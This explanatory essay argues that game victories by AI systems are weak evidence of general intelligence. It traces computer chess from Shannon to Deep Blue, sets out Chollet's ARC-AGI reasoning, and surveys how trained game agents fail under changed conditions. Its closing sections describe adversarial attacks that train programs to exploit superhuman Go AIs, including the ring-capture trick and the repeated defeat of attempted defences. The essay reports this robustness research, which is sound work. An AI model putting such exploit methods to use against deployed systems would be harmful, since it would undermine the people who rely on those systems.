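# Why success at games is weak evidence of general intelligence, and what the ARC-AGI tests measure instead

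## Why were games used to measure machine intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what people do with their minds. From the 1950s on, they judged much of their progress by games. A program that beat good human players at draughts, chess or Go seemed to be a step towards general intelligence, the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including new ones. Some people always doubted this. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) made the fullest case for doubt, arguing that enough built-in knowledge or practice data can produce a pro­gram that is a champion at one game but no good at anything else. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different kind of test, a collection of small visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI.

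Games and puzzles of this sort are benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with fixed scoring that let anyone compare one system with another. Another example is a set of photographs that every image-recognition program has to label. Researchers usually care about a benchmark as a proxy, something they can measure that stands in for something they cannot, much as an employer treats a degree as a sign of diligence. Chess was a proxy from the start. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon conceded that chess programming was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would open the way to machines that translate languages, route telephone calls or carry out logical deductions.

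### Why chess in particular

Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules fix which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The game is hard, but not hopelessly so. Its squares and pieces translate easily into numbers for a digital computer. And people generally thought that playing it well required thinking, so if a machine managed it, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

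Draughts, Nim and Go also have clear rules and clear winners, so the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains the choice of chess partly by the culture around it. Chess had a standard notation and a large literature of recorded games, which programmers could use to check new versions of their programs. It also had tournaments and, from the 1960s, the Elo rating system, so researchers could measure improvement as a number. Researchers working on translation or deduction had no comparable measure. Many people in early computing played chess, and employers looked for chess players when hiring programmers.

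Games also needed little equipment. A computer could simulate the whole game, so researchers had no robot arm to build or laboratory to run, and by 1976 a working chess program could fit into 1,024 bytes of memory. The main reason, though, was prestige. People had long taken skill at chess as a sign of a powerful mind, and the idea of a chess-playing machine fascinated the public well before computers existed. Starting in 1770, a supposed chess automaton called the Mechanical Turk toured for decades and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin, with a human player hidden inside. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built the first genuine chess machine, which could play only the ending of king and rook against king.

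Programs that played whole games appeared around 1950. As Jonathan Schaeffer (2001) recounts, Alan Turing had no computer to run his chess program on in 1951, so he worked through its steps by hand, and it lost to a weak player. Arthur Samuel's draughts program was the first to play notably well against people.

Shannon had meanwhile worked out how a machine could choose its chess moves. In principle it could follow every line of play to the end of the game and reason backwards. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, so there are some 10¹²⁰ lines. Alternatively, the machine could hold a dictionary with the right move for every position. Nobody could build one, because it would need about 10⁴³ entries. But a machine that had one would play superbly while doing nothing except looking up moves.

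What Shannon recommended was an approximation. The program looks a few moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a rough score, mostly by counting pieces:

f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + …

The letters stand for White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, the primed letters for Black's, and the dots for further terms covering the king, weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program assumes that the opponent will always pick the most damaging reply. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves to choose from. Black's best replies leave White at +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move. Programmers call this procedure minimax. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon added a shortcut, which several others seem to have found as well. The program drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move it has already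 examined, which lets the same computer look further ahead.

### The hope behind the chess machine

According to Ensmenger, Newell and Simon valued computer chess as a simulation of human thought, and insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons. Simon held that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The reasoning was that people need memory, planning and judgement to play chess, so a machine that played it well would need them too.

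*You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) gives an unusually full list of what chess demands. The paper criticizes experimental psychology, which Newell thought was accumulating small findings that did not combine into a larger understanding. One remedy he proposed was to explain every part of a single complicated task. He suggested chess because it involves search, perception, memory, planning, evaluation, redefinition of the situation and several kinds of learning, including study from books.

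Chollet takes this passage as evidence of an assumption that solving chess would mean building those general abilities into a machine. But Newell was more careful. He was writing about how people learn and play chess, said that another complex task would do just as well, and granted that "no task is universal". He also proposed a quite different remedy, a single program that takes the instructions for many small tasks, such as those in a standard intelligence test, and carries them all out. Researchers certainly did reason from chess to general thought, but that reasoning is easier to find in Simon than in Newell's paper.

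In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day in a long attack on AI. AI researchers retaliated by arranging a game between him and the chess program MacHack. Dreyfus lost, to much celebration. Ensmenger remarks that Dreyfus had never claimed to be a skilled player and that his criticism did not depend on being one.

### Deep Blue

Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

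*Deep Blue* (2001) describes the chess machine that Campbell, Hoane and Hsu built, which still recognisably followed Shannon's outline. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to 29 others. These searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to 480 specialised chess chips. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the system examined 126 million positions a second on average. In three minutes it could search every sequence of about twelve single moves, six by each side, and it followed forcing lines beyond that.

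Deep Blue relied on speed, but also on chess knowledge, much of which had been built in by people who knew the game. Its chips scored positions on more than 8,000 features, including king safety, pawn structure and rooks on the seventh rank. After the 1996 defeat, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the scoring. They added features to fix weaknesses that had shown up against Kasparov and in practice games with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue also drew on a database of grandmaster games.

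*Newsweek* billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand". Many researchers took Shannon's second option and narrowed what they meant by thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had done so in 1996, before the machine won a match, when he concluded that one can "bypass deep thinking in playing chess". In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to work out much of their science. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was annoyed by how computer chess had turned out. He now wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

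Chollet argues that computer chess taught researchers how to build a chess machine, and nothing that carried over to anything except similar board games. Ensmenger largely agrees. Minimax won tournaments and improved with every faster computer, so it crowded out programs that chose their moves more as people do. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, is naturally more favourable and credits the machine with advances in financial modelling, data mining and drug development. Both accounts can be right, because engineers applied what they had learned about parallel computers to other problems, while the chess player itself could only play chess. Kasparov later wrote in *Science* that people could no longer compete with machines soon after his defeat. Few people think their phones are intelligent, even though, as he also noted, a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

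In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott distinguished two objections to calling Deep Blue intelligent. Many commentators said that it searched "blindly" and therefore showed no intelligence at all. McDermott rejected this argument. He reasoned that any real explanation of intelligence will come down to small steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the activity of a single neuron, and that grandmasters cannot tell by introspection how a good move occurs to them. He accepted the second objection, that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent. It could win a game of chess, but it could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

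### Skill, ability and generalisation

McDermott's point matches a distinction psychologists make between skills and abilities. A skill is how well a person or system performs one known task, regardless of how they achieved that performance; a chess rating measures a skill. An ability, such as being quick to learn new card games, is a broader capacity that underlies performance on many tasks, including unpractised ones. Intelligence tests are meant to measure abilities, so they use many different tasks and assume that nobody has rehearsed them. According to Chollet, AI researchers kept measuring skills while hoping to learn about abilities.

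A system shows ability by generalising, which means handling situations that differ from those it has met before. Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar task, such as correctly sorting new photographs of cats and dogs after learning from many labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of related tasks, including unforeseen situations. A robot that could make a cup of coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, as when humans, who did not evolve to do mathematics, learn linear algebra. In 2019 the only examples of extreme generalisation Chollet could name were humans and possibly some other species.

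He also considers whether a situation is new to the system's builders as well as to the system. Developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that are new to both. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program's success on such puzzles doesn't count, because the engineer already knew how to solve them. Deep Blue met new positions in practically every game, but its builders knew chess thoroughly.

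### From Atari to ARC

Games remained popular tests of machine intelligence after 1997, but programs began to learn how to play instead of getting their strategies from experts. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that rewarding actions become more frequent. For example, a program can learn an Atari video game by using the score as its reward. In 2015, researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory showed that one such method could learn dozens of Atari games, though they trained it separately for each.

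Go offers too many moves for minimax to search far ahead, and in 2011 Ensmenger still put the best Go programs at the level of an advanced amateur. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, and surpassed every human at all three by practicing only against itself, a method called self-play.

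In 2019, AI systems beat professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2, video games in which players act in real time and see only part of the map. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. OpenAI presented it as a step towards AI that can handle "the complexity and uncertainty of the real world", restating Simon's old hope. But both Five and later Go programs had weaknesses that players well below champion level could exploit.

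The field has since shifted its focus mainly to systems that nobody built for games. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. It learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and this was enough for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, to write passable essays. A reasoning model is a large language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did from 2024.

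ARC-AGI has had three versions. ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles on coloured grids, came out with Chollet's paper in 2019 under the name Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize, a foundation, runs the tests and holds a yearly competition on them.

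## Why does beating people at a game not show general intelligence?

Chollet's argument against games turns on how people and machines come to play well. It has three steps.

1. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it. Chess skill in a person is therefore evidence of a general ability to learn.
2. A machine can reach the same skill by two other routes. Its builders can put in the knowledge it needs, or they can give it practically unlimited practice.
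3. A machine's skill at a game therefore does not reveal how well it would handle anything new.

A machine that wins at a game such as chess might be generally intelligent, but winning would not prove it.

### Are good chess players intelligent?

Chollet thinks we can "safely assume" that a person who plays chess at a high level is intelligent, but psychologists have found only a weak link between chess skill and intelligence. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies covering 1,779 people. The average correlation was .24, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in cognitive ability are associated with only about 6% of the variation in chess skill.

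Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with chess skill at .32 among unranked players and .14 among ranked ones. The correlation was also much weaker in adults than in the young. The gap between ranked and unranked players may be partly a statistical effect, since ranked players differ less from one another, but practice probably matters too. In MSUToday's *study links intelligence and chess skill*, one of the researchers suggests that people who practise enough may "circumvent limitations in cognitive ability". So people too can gain some chess skill through practice, though apparently not enough to reach the very top. According to *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, Magnus Carlsen dominated rivals who had on average had at least 6.6 more years to practise.

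Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players as a group score about half a standard deviation, or seven to eight IQ points, above non-players on cognitive tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time. Sala and Gobet think the most likely reason for the gap is that brighter people are more inclined to take up chess and do well at it. Chess skill itself depends largely on remembering tens of thousands of typical arrangements of pieces, which are of little use elsewhere. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, higher-rated players remembered larger groups of pieces when the position came from a real game, but the researchers found no significant link between group size and rating when the pieces were placed at random.

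Differences are larger on tasks that resemble chess. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 strong players, seven of them grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. The players solved 98% of puzzles that involved planning how to move balls between pegs, while the students solved 72%. On three questions with a tempting wrong answer, the players got 69% right and the students 25%. But the researchers had picked these two tasks because they require the same mental steps as chess, so either a fairly narrow skill or a general one could explain the results.

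All these studies compare people with one another, but Chollet's first step relies on a more basic ability that even a mediocre club player has. Such a player learned the game from some explanation and a modest amount of practice, and could have learned bridge or bookkeeping instead. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), distinguishes being more intelligent than someone else from being intelligent in the sense of thinking at all. Practically everyone in the chess studies was intelligent in the second sense, so a weak correlation among them does not undermine Chollet's first step. It does mean that a champion's advantage over an ordinary player is a poor guide to how much better the champion would be at something else.

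### Two ways to buy skill

The first way to give a system skill is through priors, meaning knowledge it has before it starts learning a task. In Chollet's extreme case, an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to every expected question. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist, came close to this. Block says it looked for key words such as "father" and replied with a stock question about them, and it could turn a remark back on the speaker by swapping "you" and "I". The program was about 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

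Nobody who has seen how such a program works would say it understands the problem. The engineer had to understand the problem, and the program is a record of the solution. Chollet compares it to a proof written on paper, which doesn't make the paper any more intelligent. Deep Blue had far more built into it, but he puts it at the same end of the scale.

The second way is with experience, the information about a task that a system takes in while learning it. The Next Web's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) compares two chess programs. Stockfish at the time had tens of thousands of rules that thousands of contributors had written and tuned. AlphaZero had played millions of games against itself. No person could memorise that many rules or play that many games in a lifetime.

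A program that has learned is harder to dismiss, because learning is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent, but he denies that good results prove it, because more training data can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any better at learning. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, whom The Next Web mentions as a dissenter, thinks AI research should pursue exactly the methods that improve with more data and computing power. He may well be right about how to build capable machines, but that wouldn't tell us how much of a given score came from the data.

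### A champion that only looks things up

Chollet's example of how builders can give a program skill by supplying enough data is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. For a simple video game in which a ball falls and the player slides a bat left or right to catch it, the builders would record many moments of play and store each one with the correct move. At each new moment, the program would find the nearest stored moment and make the same move. It would often miss if only a few moments were stored, because in the nearest match the ball might be on the other side of the bat, but it would rarely miss once the builders had stored enough.

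The program learns, since its play improves with more data, and it generalises a little, since it can handle moments that nobody recorded. But how far it generalises depends entirely on its rule for judging which moments are similar, and adding more recorded moments doesn't change that rule. If someone swaps the left and right controls, every stored move becomes wrong and the builders have to fill the table again. Chollet argues that a table like this could master any video game for which its builders can produce unlimited data. In 2019 he thought that the neural networks of the day were much the same, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better.

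Block had used a far larger table to argue that behaviour alone can never settle whether a machine is intelligent. Suppose that programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite. A machine that looks up its replies in this list could converse for an hour on any subject, but it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Block adds an example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, which would be a brilliant result for an amateur. An onlooker can't tell this from the games alone and has to find out how Jones chose the moves.

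Such tables, like Shannon's dictionary of chess positions, are too big for anyone to build. Matching by similarity would not shrink a chess table much, since moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a losing one. A strong chess program fits on a phone, so it must be doing something other than looking up moves in a table.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this objection to conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A lookup table covering every possible conversation could not fit inside the observable universe. If a compact program conversed equally well, we could explain its small size only by supposing that it had abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that compactness is what distinguishes a mind from a lookup table.

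The objection is half right for chess programs, because something has to explain how a small program can play well in positions it has never met. For Deep Blue, much of the explanation is that its builders understood chess and found general rules for scoring positions. AlphaZero found its own regularities during training, so it did generalise, but the evidence covers only positions in the games it had practised. The lookup table shows that a high score need not involve much generalisation, but not that any real champion works by looking things up.

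Hanoch Ben-Yami objects to Block on different grounds. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the conversation machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. If he is right, a good enough test of behaviour could detect this. Chollet's position is somewhere between the two. He does not require looking inside the machine, but he does want to know what it started with and what it practised on.

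### How much evidence is a victory?

Winning at chess could be weak evidence of general ability without being worthless. The strength of evidence can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. At a ratio of 1, the evidence is worthless. Campitelli and colleagues used a related measure, the Bayes factor, to compare their two groups. The chess players' lead on the peg puzzle was about 96 times as probable if the groups really differed as if they did not.

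Suppose a person or machine beats a strong club player at chess. The hypothesis is that the winner could also learn an unfamiliar board game to a good standard within a month. All the probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts from a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true.

| Winner | Chance of winning if the hypothesis is true | Chance of winning if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the hypothesis is true, after the win |
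|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 69% |
| A program built for chess | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| A program that first met chess last week | 5% | 0.01% | 500 | 98% |

The last column comes from multiplying the starting odds by the ratio. For the person, odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, or 69%. The chess program's victory barely changes its odds, because it would probably have won with or without general intelligence. Its builders were trying to make it win and could keep working until it did, as Deep Blue's team did after losing the first match.

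A ratio of twenty is high for people. Suppose that chess skill and cognitive ability both follow bell curves and have the correlation of .24 that Burgoyne and colleagues found. Learning that someone is the best chess player in a thousand would then multiply the odds that they are in the top tenth for cognitive ability by only about four. In the table, that would raise the person's probability from 10% to 31%. This is a much smaller increase than a ratio of twenty gives, but the person's victory is still far more informative than the program's.

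The third row shows that the argument isn't biased against machines, because the program's win there would be better evidence of general intelligence than the person's. A program that had met chess only a week earlier, with no chess knowledge built in and few games to practise on, would have no easy way to win except by learning quickly. An observer who sees only the final score can't tell which of the two programs won.

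### Are critics moving the goalposts?

Many AI researchers are tired of this kind of argument. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, "a chorus of critics" said that it wasn't thinking. People call this pattern the AI effect. Chollet quotes her, along with Fred Reed's remark that "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright". On the website Edge, McCorduck attributed the resistance to a "social, not scientific" definition of thinking, held by intellectuals who based their identity on their intelligence. She added that machines don't think like Einstein, but that most people don't either.

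Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product. Working out how to make a machine play chess takes intelligence, and the finished program is the product of that work. In a human player, the process and the product are hard to separate because the same person learns and plays, which is why Reed would deserve credit that the machine does not.

This is a good answer for chess. Critics did change their standard after Deep Blue, but they had learned that a machine could play superb chess without most of the abilities that people bring to it. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that instead of being disappointed, we should marvel at how much machines achieve without genuine intelligence.

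Crediting a machine's success to its builders is less convincing if critics can do it every time, and they can, because somebody built every machine. A critic in The American Scholar comes close to this. He starts from the old remark that a computer can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and argues that it will therefore keep producing feats that look like thought. This describes the psychiatrist program well but fits AlphaZero poorly, because its builders knew only how to make it practise, and nobody knew how to order a machine to play as it does.

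Block had already denied that his argument would rule out intelligence in every machine. When his conversation machine makes a pun, it repeats one that a programmer thought of beforehand. If programmers instead gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, whatever it worked out would be its own achievement, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents produced them. Critics should therefore tell builders in advance what standard they would accept, and it should be one that a machine could meet.

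### Could builders buy a puzzle test too?

The argument also applies to any test that Chollet might use instead of chess. If builders can engineer skill at any task they know about, they can engineer skill at puzzles. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans deserved the credit for its high marks because he had worked out the method. Intelligence tests are designed for people who haven't rehearsed the questions, but a program's builders can study them for years.

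Adding more tasks does not help much if the builders know all of them beforehand. Chollet concludes that skill at a task can show intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. But a tester still has to set particular problems in some format, and builders who know the format can put in knowledge that suits it and make up their own practice problems. In 2019 Chollet called his claims for ARC "highly speculative" and said they might fail as Newell's hopes for chess had, especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts that need no intelligence. Evidence is needed to tell whether builders did go on to raise their ARC scores through built-in knowledge and practice problems.

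A victory means little when a system without general ability would probably have won anyway, so a useful test has to make such a win less likely. Most of Chollet's requirements for a replacement do this. Neither the system nor its builders should have seen the problems beforehand, which rules out Evans's method and means that a problem loses much of its value once it is public. The tester should limit practice and avoid problems that builders can generate in unlimited numbers. The test should also state which priors it assumes, and these should be ones that people share. Otherwise, a comparison between a person and a machine may only show which started with more of the answer.

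Chollet's remaining requirements concern whether the score means anything. Different researchers who test the same system should get the same result. Test designers should also check, as psychologists do with intelligence tests, whether success on the test goes with success at a range of real tasks. Early AI researchers had taken that link for granted with chess. When Chollet published ARC, he listed it among the things he had not yet established for his own test.

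## What happened when game champions met unfamiliar conditions?

If a program's skill came from built-in knowledge or extensive practice, it might fail when the game changed or it faced a new kind of opponent. Researchers tested this repeatedly between 2017 and 2024. Nearly all the programs tested were neural networks trained for a single game, so the results are weak evidence about today's large language models, but they are still the most direct evidence of what the famous victories meant.

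### Small changes to Atari games

Many Atari cartridges included extra modes to keep people entertained. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these modes to test DQN, the method DeepMind had used to train programs to play dozens of Atari games. DQN trains a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained the program on the ordinary version of a game for 50 million frames, then tested it in another mode without further training.

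In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The trained player scored 31.4 points on the ordinary version. In a mode with the same pictures, where the only difference is that some cars speed up and slow down, it scored about half as much. A network that had trained in that mode from the start did nearly as well there as the first one had done on the ordinary game. The other games showed similar gaps:

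| Change to the game | Score after training on the ordinary game | Score after training on the changed game |
|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| *Freeway*: buses, more traffic, higher speeds | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| *Breakout*: bricks invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| *Space Invaders*: the shields move | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| *Hero*: play starts at level 5 instead of level 1 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

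The *Freeway* mode with buses is hard, since even a network trained on it scored only 4.8. But a program that repeats one fixed action, presumably "up", scores 5.0 there, so the trained player did worse than a program that takes no input from the screen. Practice even seems to have done some harm. When Farebrother and colleagues tested the player at intervals during training, its scores in the harder *Freeway* modes rose at first and then fell, while it kept improving at the ordinary game.

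The network had still learned something reusable. In a second experiment, the researchers discouraged it from memorising by penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This helped only a little when they moved the network straight to a new mode. But after another 50 million frames of training in the mode with buses, it reached 25.4 points, while a network trained from scratch for 100 million frames reached 7.5.

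A better-known example is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard method called A3C on *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 if it also received the positions of the objects. The researchers' own system, which learned rules of cause and effect about objects and used them to plan, averaged 41.4. But the paper does not report A3C's score on ordinary *Breakout*, so nobody can tell how much the moved paddle lowered its score. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of the practice that Farebrother and colleagues gave DQN.

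### How many levels does a player need?

These networks may have failed because they were trained on only one road or one wall, and more varied training does help. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much better on those levels than on new ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Larger networks narrowed the gap.

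Their follow-up, Procgen, did the same with sixteen games. AI agents typically had to train on 500 to 1,000 levels of a game before they could cope with new ones, and in some games the gap between their performance on training levels and new levels closed only at around 10,000. People can usually manage a new level of a platform game after playing a few.

Chollet objects that a player that passes such a test has shown only local generalisation, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. The builders also have the generator and can produce as many practice levels as they like. His objection is fair, but the experiments usefully showed that the networks could avoid memorising their training levels, and roughly how much variety in those levels this required.

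### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice, completed in ten months, were far more varied, but it never played the whole game. Dota players choose from 117 characters, called heroes, and Five could handle 17 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The team also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts decided what each hero bought and in what order. Adding heroes was slow. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, Five played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of human players, which was not good enough for a match against professionals (OpenAI, 2019).

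OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it. In four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and won 42 of them. Five's success rate of 99.4% is slightly inflated because Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, Five won 99.0%.

Chollet calls Five "very brittle" because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Very few players managed this. Only 29 teams beat Five, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one of them won ten of the 42 games that Five lost. Many of the winners were also highly skilled. The first was a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s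 Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 people beat Five in competitive games and that most of them held the game's highest rank. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against ordinary game bots.

The team with ten wins used the same plan every time, called split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack several parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one place. Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have denied it the fights it was best at. A human team would probably have tried something else after losing two or three games this way. Five could not learn from its defeats because OpenAI had switched its learning off for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Switching it on might not have helped much, because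 Five needed so many games to learn anything.

Five also coped with one situation its training had not covered. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could control some of a team's heroes while people played the others. OpenAI had assumed this would need special training and was surprised at how well it worked.

### AlphaStar on familiar maps

DeepMind designed its StarCraft II player, AlphaStar, to avoid weaknesses that opponents could exploit. An early version could play only one of the game's three races, on one map. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent (a separately trained player) experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days. This version beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. Komincz then won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. DeepMind had trained that prototype for only seven days, so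 it may have lost as much from too little practice as from any difficulty with the camera.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the final version, which played all three races. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then played against one another and against earlier versions for 44 days, with 16,000 games running at once for each agent. Nine of the twelve were used only to find weaknesses in the three main agents or in the whole group. After this training, the system was better than 99.8% of ranked human players.

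AlphaStar earned that rating under conditions that suited it. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well people could exploit it over repeated games. A few weeks before the test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps in use. Human players have to learn new maps whenever this happens, but the researchers did not retrain AlphaStar. They tested it only on the four maps, out of seven, that had also been in the old set, so we don't know how well it would have played on the other three.

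### The Go program that loses to a trick

Researchers found a much clearer failure in Go, without changing the rules, the board or the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. It searches ahead before each move, and Go programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. Even without search, KataGo is competitive with top professionals.

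The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner learns little from losing badly to a much stronger player, so the researchers started the program against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

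The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass. After that change, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games, so the researchers trained another one.

The second attacker exploits a deeper weakness. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only one move before it loses the ring. At 4,096 visits a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits a move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

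Training the attacker took only about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every human, yet amateurs easily beat the attacker.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have beaten several more of the best Go programs in the same way, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

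### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the attacker began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept up the attack on later versions and tried two more defences of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but not a fresh one. The main results from both groups are:

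| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, attacker retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence for longer | Ring, attacker retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, same defence for longer | A pointless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, newer attacks added to its training | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
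| After the nine-round arms race | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so the rows with different numbers of visits are not directly comparable. Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target.

The other defence was to replace KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to professional strength, but it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play itself is the problem, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never reach the kind of position in which its misjudgement would lose it the game.

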